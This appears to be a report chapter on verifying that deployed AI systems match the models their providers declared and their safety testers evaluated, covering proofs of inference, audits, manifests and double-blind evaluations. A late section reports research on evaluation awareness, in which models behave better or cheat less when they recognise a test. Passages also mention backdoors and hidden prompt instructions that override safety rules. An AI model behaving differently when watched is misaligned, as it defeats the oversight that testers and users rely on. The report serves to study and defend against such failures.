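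Because the hypothetical company has published its weights, anyone with a suitable computer could use Token-DiFR to check its service. They would need the exact system prompt and template, or an honest service would appear dishonest. At temperature zero the model's output involves no random choice, so the check needs no seed or other cooperation from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several outside providers of a small Llama model.

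At higher temperatures, the provider must not choose the seed after seeing the request. Otherwise it could try different seeds until it got an answer it liked. If a model starts to help with a dangerous request in 2% of attempts, the provider would need about 50 tries on average to find a seed that produces such an answer, and that answer would pass the check.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send a compressed record of the model's internal numbers with the answer. It can detect 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens, but it proves less, because a cheating provider could write any text, run it through the declared model, and record the internal numbers. The record would match perfectly even though the model didn't write the text.

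### Spot checks when the weights are secret

Outsiders can't recompute the answers of a model whose weights are secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits instead. The company first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model. While serving users, it also commits to the scores used to choose each word. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and, after receiving the answers, asks the company to prove how far the scores for those requests were from the ones the full-precision model would have given.

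A service that runs the declared model will still show small differences from rounding. A substitute model shifts the scores, and lower precision spreads them out. The pattern becomes clear only over many requests, so no single audit has to be conclusive. The commitments reduced throughput by about 1%, and only the audited requests need the computationally intensive proof. IMMACULATE can also catch a provider that bills for more hidden reasoning than its model did, which nobody could detect from the answers.

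The guarantee covers a company that cheats to save money. Guo and colleagues exclude one that is willing to spend extra to serve some people a different model. They also assume that the company misbehaves on at least 10% of requests and can't tell the auditor from a customer. A company that quietly kept an unrestricted model for one government client would meet neither assumption.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that runs the check in a TEE without having to fit the whole model inside it. The company divides the model's layers into blocks and, for each request, records the numbers entering and leaving each block. It gives the customer hashes of these records. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and a TEE on the company's side recomputes only those blocks, using the secret weights, and checks that the results match the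 records within a tolerance. If every block's output follows from its input, and each block's input matches the previous block's output, the whole answer came from the declared weights.

AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, so a customer who paid for a specialised model could check that the company had trained it as agreed. AFTUNE leaves attacks on the TEE out of scope. This is a big omission when the company controls the building, given how cheaply researchers extracted TEE keys in 2025.

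*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also has the company commit to the model's intermediate numbers and then reveal a few of them on request. On a Llama model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. An older system called zkLLM, which proves the entire computation, took 388 seconds. The newer method is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces. Its full proof is about 3.4 megabytes and contains some of the model's weights and internal numbers.

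### How a proof can be easier than the calculation

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require a trusted inspector or a trusted chip. They are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose grid A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), grid B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check this without multiplying the grids, a user picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and calculates

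B·r = (17, 23), and then A·(17, 23) = (63, 143).

The user then calculates C·r, which is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145 and the claim would have failed. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. If the random numbers are drawn from a large enough range, a wrong product has almost no chance of passing.

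If the company knew r in advance, it could change the first row of C to (21, 21), which is wrong but still gives 63. So the company has to commit to its results before anyone picks the random numbers in r. In proofs that need no back-and-forth between the two sides, the software gets the random numbers by hashing the commitments, so changing a result also changes those numbers.

*Maverick* (2026) applies delegated multiplication directly. The user's own computer evaluates part of the model, hands other work to a server, and checks the results. The server only runs ordinary inference. Zero-knowledge systems are more complex because they let the user check an answer without having any part of the model or learning anything about the weights.

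### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released the code of FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to detect when a routing service has swapped the model to save money or an attacker has tampered with the answers. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

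1. **Commitment.** The company encodes its weights and publishes a short commitment to them. This took about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. **Proof.** The company answers the request as usual. Afterwards, separate hardware repeats the calculation, records each multiplication, rounding and other operation, and produces a proof that these steps used the committed weights and led to the answer.
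3. **Verification.** The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer. It needs no GPU and no access to the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens a second. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The proof hides the weights, the model's internal numbers and the choice of experts, but not the architecture.

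Proofs of this kind were impractically slow until recently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM, on a model with 13 billion weights, would have needed about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That proof ran on a much smaller machine, so the improvement since then is not all due to software.

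Other groups are making similar progress. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight per token. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the weights used. Sable ran on a faster GPU than zkLLM. It also doesn't yet hide the weights, though that would hardly matter for a company that has already published them.

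孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains that FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second by proving 24 requests together, which took 223 seconds, and counting every token in each 1,024-token request. In the main test, each proof checked only one word of output, the first after the prompt. When the team checked every word of the replies, proving took no longer, but the rate was about 39 tokens a second counting only the replies. Proving a single request took 58 seconds.

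FlashProve still used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software on the same requests, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. According to 孙, the comparison was with the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Models need more GPU time per token to write than to read, so the ratio may be lower for long answers.

Several other limits keep FlashProve out of ordinary use for now.

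- It handles at most 1,024 tokens of text. An agent's system prompt and tool descriptions can easily exceed that before the user has typed anything.
- It proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while most services use floating-point arithmetic. The two can disagree about the next word.
- The proof comes after the answer. An agent may already have acted on a tampered reply by the time anyone discovers the problem, and nobody can take back information that has leaked.
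- Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all describe exactly the same system.

The last point is an example of the gap between a specification and a program. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The theorem applies to a slow verifier written in Lean, and the fast verifier that people would use agreed with the slow one on every test. The team wanted formal proofs partly because Claude helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The program that creates the proofs for the verifier to check has no formal proof of correctness. In principle, a bug there could leak the company's weights, but it shouldn't make a false proof pass.

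Anthropic described FlashProve as "intermediate progress", and work on a version for commercial services has begun. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design in which the work of proving grows with the number of weights a request uses and skips idle experts. The design needs about 32 bytes of stored data for each weight, or 12.8 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, which a large AI company can afford.

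### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word fingerprints | A genuine copy of the model to compare with | About 120 short queries | That nothing except a swapped model would shift the answers |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the full prompt and the seed | One pass through the model per checked answer | Whoever runs the check |
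| IMMACULATE | Commitments, and requests that look ordinary | About 1% of throughput, plus some proofs | The auditor, and that the company cheats only for profit |
| AFTUNE | Hashes from the company and access to its TEE | Recording every request and recomputing a few blocks | The chip maker and the building's security |
| FlashProve | A commitment and a proof | 70 to 95 times the GPU time for each proved request | The cryptography and the verifier's code |

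Token-DiFR is the best choice for the hypothetical company because the company's weights are public and the check takes little compute. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful to companies that keep their weights secret, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and to users who can't run a 400-billion-weight model to check one answer.

### How many answers to check

Nobody has to prove every answer. Suppose the company uses the wrong model for a fraction p of its requests, and an auditor checks n random answers with a method that never misses. The probability of catching at least one is

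1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a company that swaps 1% of its answers. If the company swaps only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%. Weaker tests require more checks. Guo and colleagues give the example of a test that recognises only 1% of bad answers. To have a 95% chance of catching the company with this test, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks if the company cheats on 10% of requests, and about 300,000 if it cheats on 0.1%.

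The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the service, so auditing adds a much smaller percentage to a big company's bill. Proving 1% of equal-sized requests with FlashProve would add 70–95% to the GPU bill. At that rate, proving 300 requests a day would add only 0.2–0.3% for a service with 10 million daily requests, but would more than triple the bill for a service with 10,000, because it would have to prove 3% of them.

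Random checks work well for catching widespread cheating but will probably miss a single targeted swap. If the company changes one answer out of a million, the auditor has to check 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A user who cares about one particular answer, such as a review of security-critical code, would do better to demand proof that the declared model produced it.

These calculations assume that the company can't adapt to the sample. If it knew in advance which 300 requests the auditor would pick, it could use the declared model for those and a cheaper one for everything else. If it could edit its records after the auditor picked, it could rerun those 300 requests on the declared model and present the new answers as the ones it had sent. The company therefore has to commit to its records before the auditor picks the sample, and it must not be able to predict which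 requests will be picked.

1. The company commits to all the day's requests and answers by publishing one hash that covers them.
2. Users check that the answers they received are in the committed list, so that the company can't leave out the ones it swapped.
3. The auditor picks the sample using random numbers that the company couldn't predict.
4. The company proves each chosen answer by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

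The deadline rule in step 4 has to apply even when servers break down, because if the company could excuse itself from 1% of the proofs, it could hide a 1% substitution completely. Step 2 is probably the weakest in practice, because few people will check whether their answers are on a list unless their software does it for them.

### The right model can still be unsafe

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced a particular answer from a particular input. The proof would still be valid if those weights contained a backdoor and the input triggered it. For claim B, FlashProve could assure users that the company hadn't replaced its model with one that refuses less. Somebody would still have to judge whether the committed model refuses reliably and whether it is the one that safety testers examined.

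The input needs as much attention as the weights, because the company may want to keep part of it secret, such as the system prompt. If the secret part includes an instruction to ignore the safety rules, the dangerous answer still comes from the declared model, and a proof that leaves the hidden text out of the public statement will pass. The company would at least have to commit to its system prompt separately and prove that it used that prompt to produce the answer.

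None of these methods supports Claim A, that the agent asks before it deletes files, because the harness enforces that behavior. They could give some support to Claim C, that every request passes through the published filter. Filter models are usually small, so proving their scores takes much less computation. At FlashProve's rate of 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight and token, a filter with a billion weights would need roughly half a second of GPU time to prove its score for a 1,000-token request. The company would also have to prove that it compared the score with the declared threshold, and that the filter and the main model read the same request. The proof would show that the filter calculated its score correctly, but it wouldn't rule out a low score for a request for help with a weapon.

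## Matching the evaluated system to the deployed one

Even if the hypothetical company can prove that its declared model wrote every answer its agent gave last month, users still need to know whether the safety testers examined the same system. The evaluated system is the exact combination of weights, prompts, filters and settings that the testers examined, and the deployed system is the combination that answers users. Often the only public link between the two is a shared name.

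### One name, 24 systems

The company has written four system prompts for its agent, Assistant 2: one each for the website, the phone app, business customers and a trial of a friendlier tone. It uses three versions of the safety filter, because engineers are gradually replacing the old one and trying out a third. The servers run the weights at 16 bits, or at 4 bits when demand is high. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 systems called Assistant 2, and testers who examined one know much less about the other 23.

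Four well-chosen tests could cover every prompt, filter and precision at least once, but they would leave 20 of the 24 combinations untested. This matters because parts that work separately can fail together. For example, if the business prompt tells the model to answer in tables and one of the filters was trained only on ordinary prose, that filter may miss dangerous content in tables. Testers would find this failure only if they tried that prompt with that filter.

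A model can also change while keeping the same name. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) says that Google may update the card with new evaluations as the model "is improved or revised". Updating the card is better than leaving old results in place, but anyone who quotes the results has to give a date as well as the model's name.

### A manifest for the whole system

A manifest is a list of a system's parts with a hash of each, like the one Camargo recommends. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposed a manifest in April 2026 for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but applicants want evidence that the agency used the rubric it had adopted.

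1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and serving software, and puts it in a transparency log.
2. When the TEE starts, the chip measures these parts. A verifier independent of the agency compares the measurement with the manifest.
3. For each application, the system hashes the file that the applicant sent, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the model's output.
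4. The TEE signs these hashes together with the measurement and a timestamp from an outside authority. The agency stores the signed record in a log where people can detect changes.

An applicant who appeals can then ask an auditor to check that the model read the right file and that nobody switched the rubric halfway through the round. The design has no prototype yet. Its main institutional weakness is that the agency might maintain the manifest that others use to judge it, so the proposal's preferred custodian is a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations.

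The grant manifest names no tools or safety filters. The company's agent has both, so its manifest needs more entries.

| Part | What the company hashes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The file as served, after any quantisation, with its adapters |
| Prompt | The system prompt and the chat template |
| Filter | Its weights, instructions and code |
| Tools | Their code, descriptions and permissions |
| Settings | The filter's switch and threshold, the temperature and so on |
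| Serving code | The server program, the harness and the compiled GPU code |

The company then hashes the whole list to get one identifier:

ID = H(h_weights ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_filter ‖ h_tools ‖ h_settings ‖ h_code).

The separate hashes let outsiders see which part has changed. The combined hash stops the company from mixing parts that passed in different tests and describing the result as tested. If the testers put the ID in their report and the server attests the same ID, a user's software can check that the two match.

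A manifest can't capture everything that shapes an agent's behaviour. The company can hash the rule that inserts today's date, a user's saved notes or a web page into the prompt, but the inserted text differs for each request. It can hash the description of a search tool, but not the search engine behind the tool if another company runs it.

### Which changes need new tests

Every change to a prompt produces a new ID. If each new ID required weeks of expert testing, the company would either stop fixing things or ignore the rule. A more workable rule is to repeat only the tests for safety claims that the change could affect.

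| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New weights or a new adapter | All tests of the model's behaviour, including expert probing |
| New precision, compiler or chip | Automated refusal tests, and a comparison with the tested version |
| New system prompt or template | Automated refusal tests, with and without the filter |
| New tool | Every path by which the agent could delete a file, and what harm the model could now do with the tool |
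| New filter threshold | The filter's saved scores from the last test |
| New colours on the website | Nothing |

Some of these checks are quick. For example, if the company kept the filter's scores, it can calculate in seconds what a new threshold would have blocked. Even small prompt changes need careful checking, as Anthropic's one-line instruction limiting answer length showed.

Automated tests can also be too small to detect a change. If a model's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in 3,000 dangerous requests rises from 30 to 60, and an unchanged model would almost never fail 60 or more times. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number rises from 3 to 6, and an unchanged model would fail 6 or more times in about one test out of 12.

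Small losses can add up too. If a company compares each release with the previous one and accepts a drop of half a percentage point each time, its model could go from refusing 99% of dangerous requests to 94% in ten releases without failing the company's test. The company should compare each release with the last one that testers examined fully.

Urgent fixes need an exception. If somebody finds a prompt that gets past the refusals, the company should update its filter to block it at once, then test the new filter by a fixed deadline. Companies will be tempted to call too many changes urgent or minor. With a public log of manifests, outsiders could at least notice that the filter had changed and no new test report had followed.

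### Grok's published prompts

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone could follow changes to them.

The MechaHitler episode followed in July. The public prompts contained the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but xAI also blamed a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was absent from the history of the published prompts, so someone who had read every published change would not have seen it.

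Willison later added two corrections to the same post, but he didn't withdraw the point about the missing line. The corrections concern a different claim, that a new version called Grok 4 Heavy was hiding its prompt. He thought this might be a display bug, or that Heavy might have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

Nothing here shows that xAI left the line out on purpose. Its staff updated the public repository by hand, and Willison recommended that the repository update itself whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would keep staff from forgetting, but they might not have been enough in July, because xAI traced the fault to a change in code upstream of the bot. A program that copies one prompt file to GitHub won't copy text that another program adds later. The company in this example would therefore have to include in its manifest every program that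 can add text to the model's input, or hash the full input for each request, as the grant design does.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". That version wrote long, chatty answers with a lot of emoji, and people who downloaded Maverick got a noticeably different model. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The released version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

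Comparing hashes would have exposed the mismatch on the first day. LMArena could have required a hash of the model behind each entry, and anyone could have compared it with a hash of the downloaded weights.

The score was also the best of many, a problem that matching hashes would not have fixed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4 and published the best score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Meta could have released exactly that variant, with a matching hash, and the score would still have been too high. A company could do the same with refusal tests. To prevent this, testers should register each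 model before testing it and publish every result.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way to tie a test result to the answers users receive, without the company revealing its weights or the auditor revealing the test questions.

1. **Prepare.** The company sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version. This step is optional.
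2. **Audit.** The company and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE. The company then loads the model, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The tests run in a sandbox so that neither side's code can tamper with the record. The TEE signs the overall score together with hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches these statements and loads the model. It stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit score.

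Step 3 would have ruled out a swap like Meta's. It also gives a user who receives a dangerous answer evidence to show a regulator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the audited model had been driving.

A prototype built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

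| | TEE, 4-bit model | Same number of processor cores without a TEE, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about six minutes. The TEE cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processor without a TEE.) Most of the cost came from having no GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. That estimate may be too high, because Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for confidential H100s.

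The optional first step has a more serious flaw than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues would let a company serve the full model while relying on an audit of the compressed one as an approximation, but the two can behave differently. A toy model that refuses when its three weights add up to more than 1 again shows how. If the weights are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.26, they add up to 0.98, so the full model helps with the dangerous request. Rounding gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, so the compressed model refuses and passes the audit. The signed link between the two hashes would still be genuine. Companies should have to serve the version that the auditors tested.

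The published protocol specifies the model, the test code and the questions. For an agent, the company would have to add the system prompt, filter and tools to what both TEEs check. Users of the prototype must also trust Amazon, which makes the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware and letting people choose which result to believe. An attacker would then have to break every TEE to deceive someone who insisted on all the results, but would need to break only one to steal the model or the questions.

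### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

Test questions lose their value once a company has seen them, because they may end up in its training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models researchers examined. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a trial in which Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model.

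AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, ran one of the two evaluations. It used prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

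The AVERI evaluation ran in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. The machine held PySyft, Google's serving software, the Gemini weights and the encrypted prompts. In the general procedure, each side checks the machine's attestation, uploads its material and approves the other's code before anything runs. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers.

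Each side may also want to keep some code secret, and that code could leak the other side's data. The plan was to let hidden code call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two grids of numbers, none of which can send data out of the machine. Rewriting Google's software to fit this rule was too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and the list did not cover all of it either. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

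Trask and colleagues explain that a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this trial the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders can't rebuild the operating system bit for bit because its build requires secret signing keys. The arrangement protected well against prompts leaking into Google's training data by accident, but much less well against Google reading them deliberately.

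The trial also did little to connect the tested model with the public one. Trask and colleagues report no safety scores and describe no check that the weights in the enclave were those behind the public Gemini service. Google chose which weights to load, and a more cautious variant would have been harder to notice because the evaluators weren't allowed to look at them. Google could fix this by putting the hash of the weights in the signed test record and having its public servers attest to the same hash. Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU, so this looks feasible for at least the smaller models. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

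### A hash for every snapshot

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a broader scheme in August 2026. Tang objected that when a laboratory publishes a system card, which describes a model's safety tests, outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one on sale or that the transcripts are complete. The model sold as "Model 4.5" may change from one day to the next.

Tang proposed three steps. First, the laboratory would include a hash in each deployed snapshot's model ID and run the snapshot deterministically, so that a replay gives the same answers. Second, it would run the system-card tests in a trusted execution environment that records complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. Third, it would place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit to revealing it later, for example once public models had overtaken it on every risk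 the laboratory tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular answers.

This is the most complete of the proposals because it covers a model from testing to retirement. It also gives a laboratory that might cheat today a reason to worry about being caught in three years. But whether it worked would depend on some of the details.

The hash has to cover the whole manifest. If it covers only the weights, the company can switch off the filter without changing the model ID. Users also need attestation or proofs from the start, since the server could report a false hash. Replaying requests would expose a false hash, but only someone who has the weights can do that. The escrow holder could replay a random sample of each month's requests instead of waiting for the reveal.

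A complete transcript of one test run doesn't show how many runs there were. The laboratory could practice the test outside the TEE, adjust the model until it did well, and then record the successful attempt. An outside tester can prevent practice on the same questions by keeping them secret, as AVERI did, but then the transcripts can't be published until the tester has retired the questions.

A company that has to reveal its weights once public models overtake its own on every risk could argue for years about whether they had. A fixed date with a narrow exception would be easier to enforce. An exact replay years later may also require the original chips and drivers. Revealing the weights also lets people retrain them to remove the refusals, so the company would have to be right that the model was no longer dangerous.

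### When the model recognises the test

Even if the evaluated and deployed systems are bit-for-bit identical, the model may behave differently in the two settings if it recognises that it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, doesn't require a planted backdoor. Tests often contain clues that a capable model can detect, such as invented companies, oddly convenient evidence of wrongdoing or files with names like "grader.py".

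A model might recognise 80% of the dangerous requests in a test as artificial and refuse all of those, but help with 2% of the dangerous requests it takes to be real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. If the model mistakes 5% of real dangerous requests for tests, its failure rate in use would be 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%, almost five times as high, even though the tested and deployed models have the same hash.

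*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in a later experimental model. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and fell when they added it. In March 2026, Apollo Research reported that such reasoning increased while OpenAI was training o3 and later models to be more capable, so laboratories may produce evaluation awareness without trying to. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that also found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

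In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into text before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Testers who only search a model's written reasoning for words like "test" will therefore undercount such cases.

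Anthropic now uses internal readings to estimate how often evaluation awareness affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model found this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post rightly criticizes Anthropic's system card for giving little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers know they should adjust the results but not in which direction.

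The direction does seem to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

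OpenAI found something close to the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

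Hsu and Arnesen then tried telling the models about the test. Stating only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line identified the task as a benchmark and also gave its objective, which was to measure the model's behaviour. A model that treats a task as a test of coding speed may ignore a warning that it would follow in real work. If so, a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and no fixed correction will work for every test.

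OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and use. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) sets out three kinds of evidence that the company relies on: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. It acknowledges that each has shortcomings. For fixed tests, it discusses evaluation awareness and external validity, which is whether results carry over to real use.

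Building tests from real use is a partial remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes tests in which a new model continues the beginnings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI reports that this realistic context seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. Matching the manifests also helps, because a test that uses the deployed prompt, tools and settings gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

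Outside testers can't easily use this method, because the company holds the conversations and its customers didn't write them for strangers to read. A TEE like the one in Google's trial might let an auditor run such a test without seeing the conversations.

The method is also poor at finding rare failures, as OpenAI acknowledges. If one conversation in a million contains a serious request for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. To check claim B, that the model refuses such requests, testers have to write most of the requests themselves, and the model may recognise them as tests.

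## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

An outside tester can work only with what the company lets them see. Both the company and a regulator deciding what to demand from it have good reasons to keep some things private. Nobel and colleagues argue that policymakers should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of openness for each component, instead of classifying whole systems as open or closed. The audience matters as much as the component, since a file that would be dangerous to post on a public website may be safe to show to six inspectors.

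### Five forms of disclosure

| Form | What it can support | Whom users have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Claim A (asks before deleting) for people who run the agent themselves, and public testing of claim B (refuses to help with biological weapons) | Nobody, as far as the files go, but a chip maker for what a server runs | The company can't take anything back |
| Publishing the safety-relevant parts | Claim A, if nothing unpublished can get round the check | The company, about everything it left out | Redesigning the system so that those parts stand alone |
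| Inspection under confidentiality | All three claims, for the version inspected | The inspectors | Weeks to years of expert time |
| Escrow | Claims about what ran on a past date | Whoever holds the copy | Secure storage |
| Proofs without disclosure | That a committed program or model produced an answer | The cryptography, or a chip maker | Extra computation |

None of these forms of disclosure can show whether every request passes through the filter (claim C) without evidence from the servers. An inspector can collect that evidence on site, but only for the days of the visit.

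Partial publication works only if the company has divided its system well, as in the sandboxed design for claim A. In the company's original harness, the command tool could also delete files, so publishing only `delete_file` would have made readers more confident than they should have been.

Escrow means leaving a copy of the source code with an independent holder, who releases it under agreed conditions. Businesses have long used it to protect themselves in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. For AI safety, it would be most useful after an accident, when investigators need the exact version that was running. The holder has to compare the copy's hash with the one that the servers attest. Otherwise, the company could deposit a cleaner version than the one it runs. Audrey Tang's proposal adds a promise to make the copy public later. Neither escrow nor later publication helps a user who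 has to decide today whether to trust the agent.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't show that a model refuses dangerous requests, but an auditor can test that without receiving the weights, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) explain in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this inside a TEE with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs. This test went further than the double-blind trial at Google because the tools also recorded the model's internal activity. The TEE slowed ordinary answers by about 7% and answers with the recording tools by about 33%. Most of the larger slowdown came from how the tools make the processor and GPU exchange messages, which engineers could partly fix. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the TEE platform.

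### What publication adds, and what it costs

The best argument for publishing source code is that the company can't choose who reads it, so rivals and hostile journalists can examine it too. A company that picks its own inspectors can pick lenient ones, and inspectors who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on it.

Publishing source code also lets people keep checking it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because the company keeps changing its system. Readers of a public repository can examine every update, although often nobody does.

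Other developers can reuse what a company publishes, including its approval checks and tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the model evaluator METR writes that researchers at AI companies study their rivals' public documents to learn how to train and monitor models, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share such details privately. Cotra adds that these documents usually lack the detail that would make them really useful.

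Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to hide a harness's code, since OpenAI publishes the code for Codex and Google publishes the code for Gemini CLI. It is a much stronger reason to hide model weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train and which a competitor could start using the day they were released.

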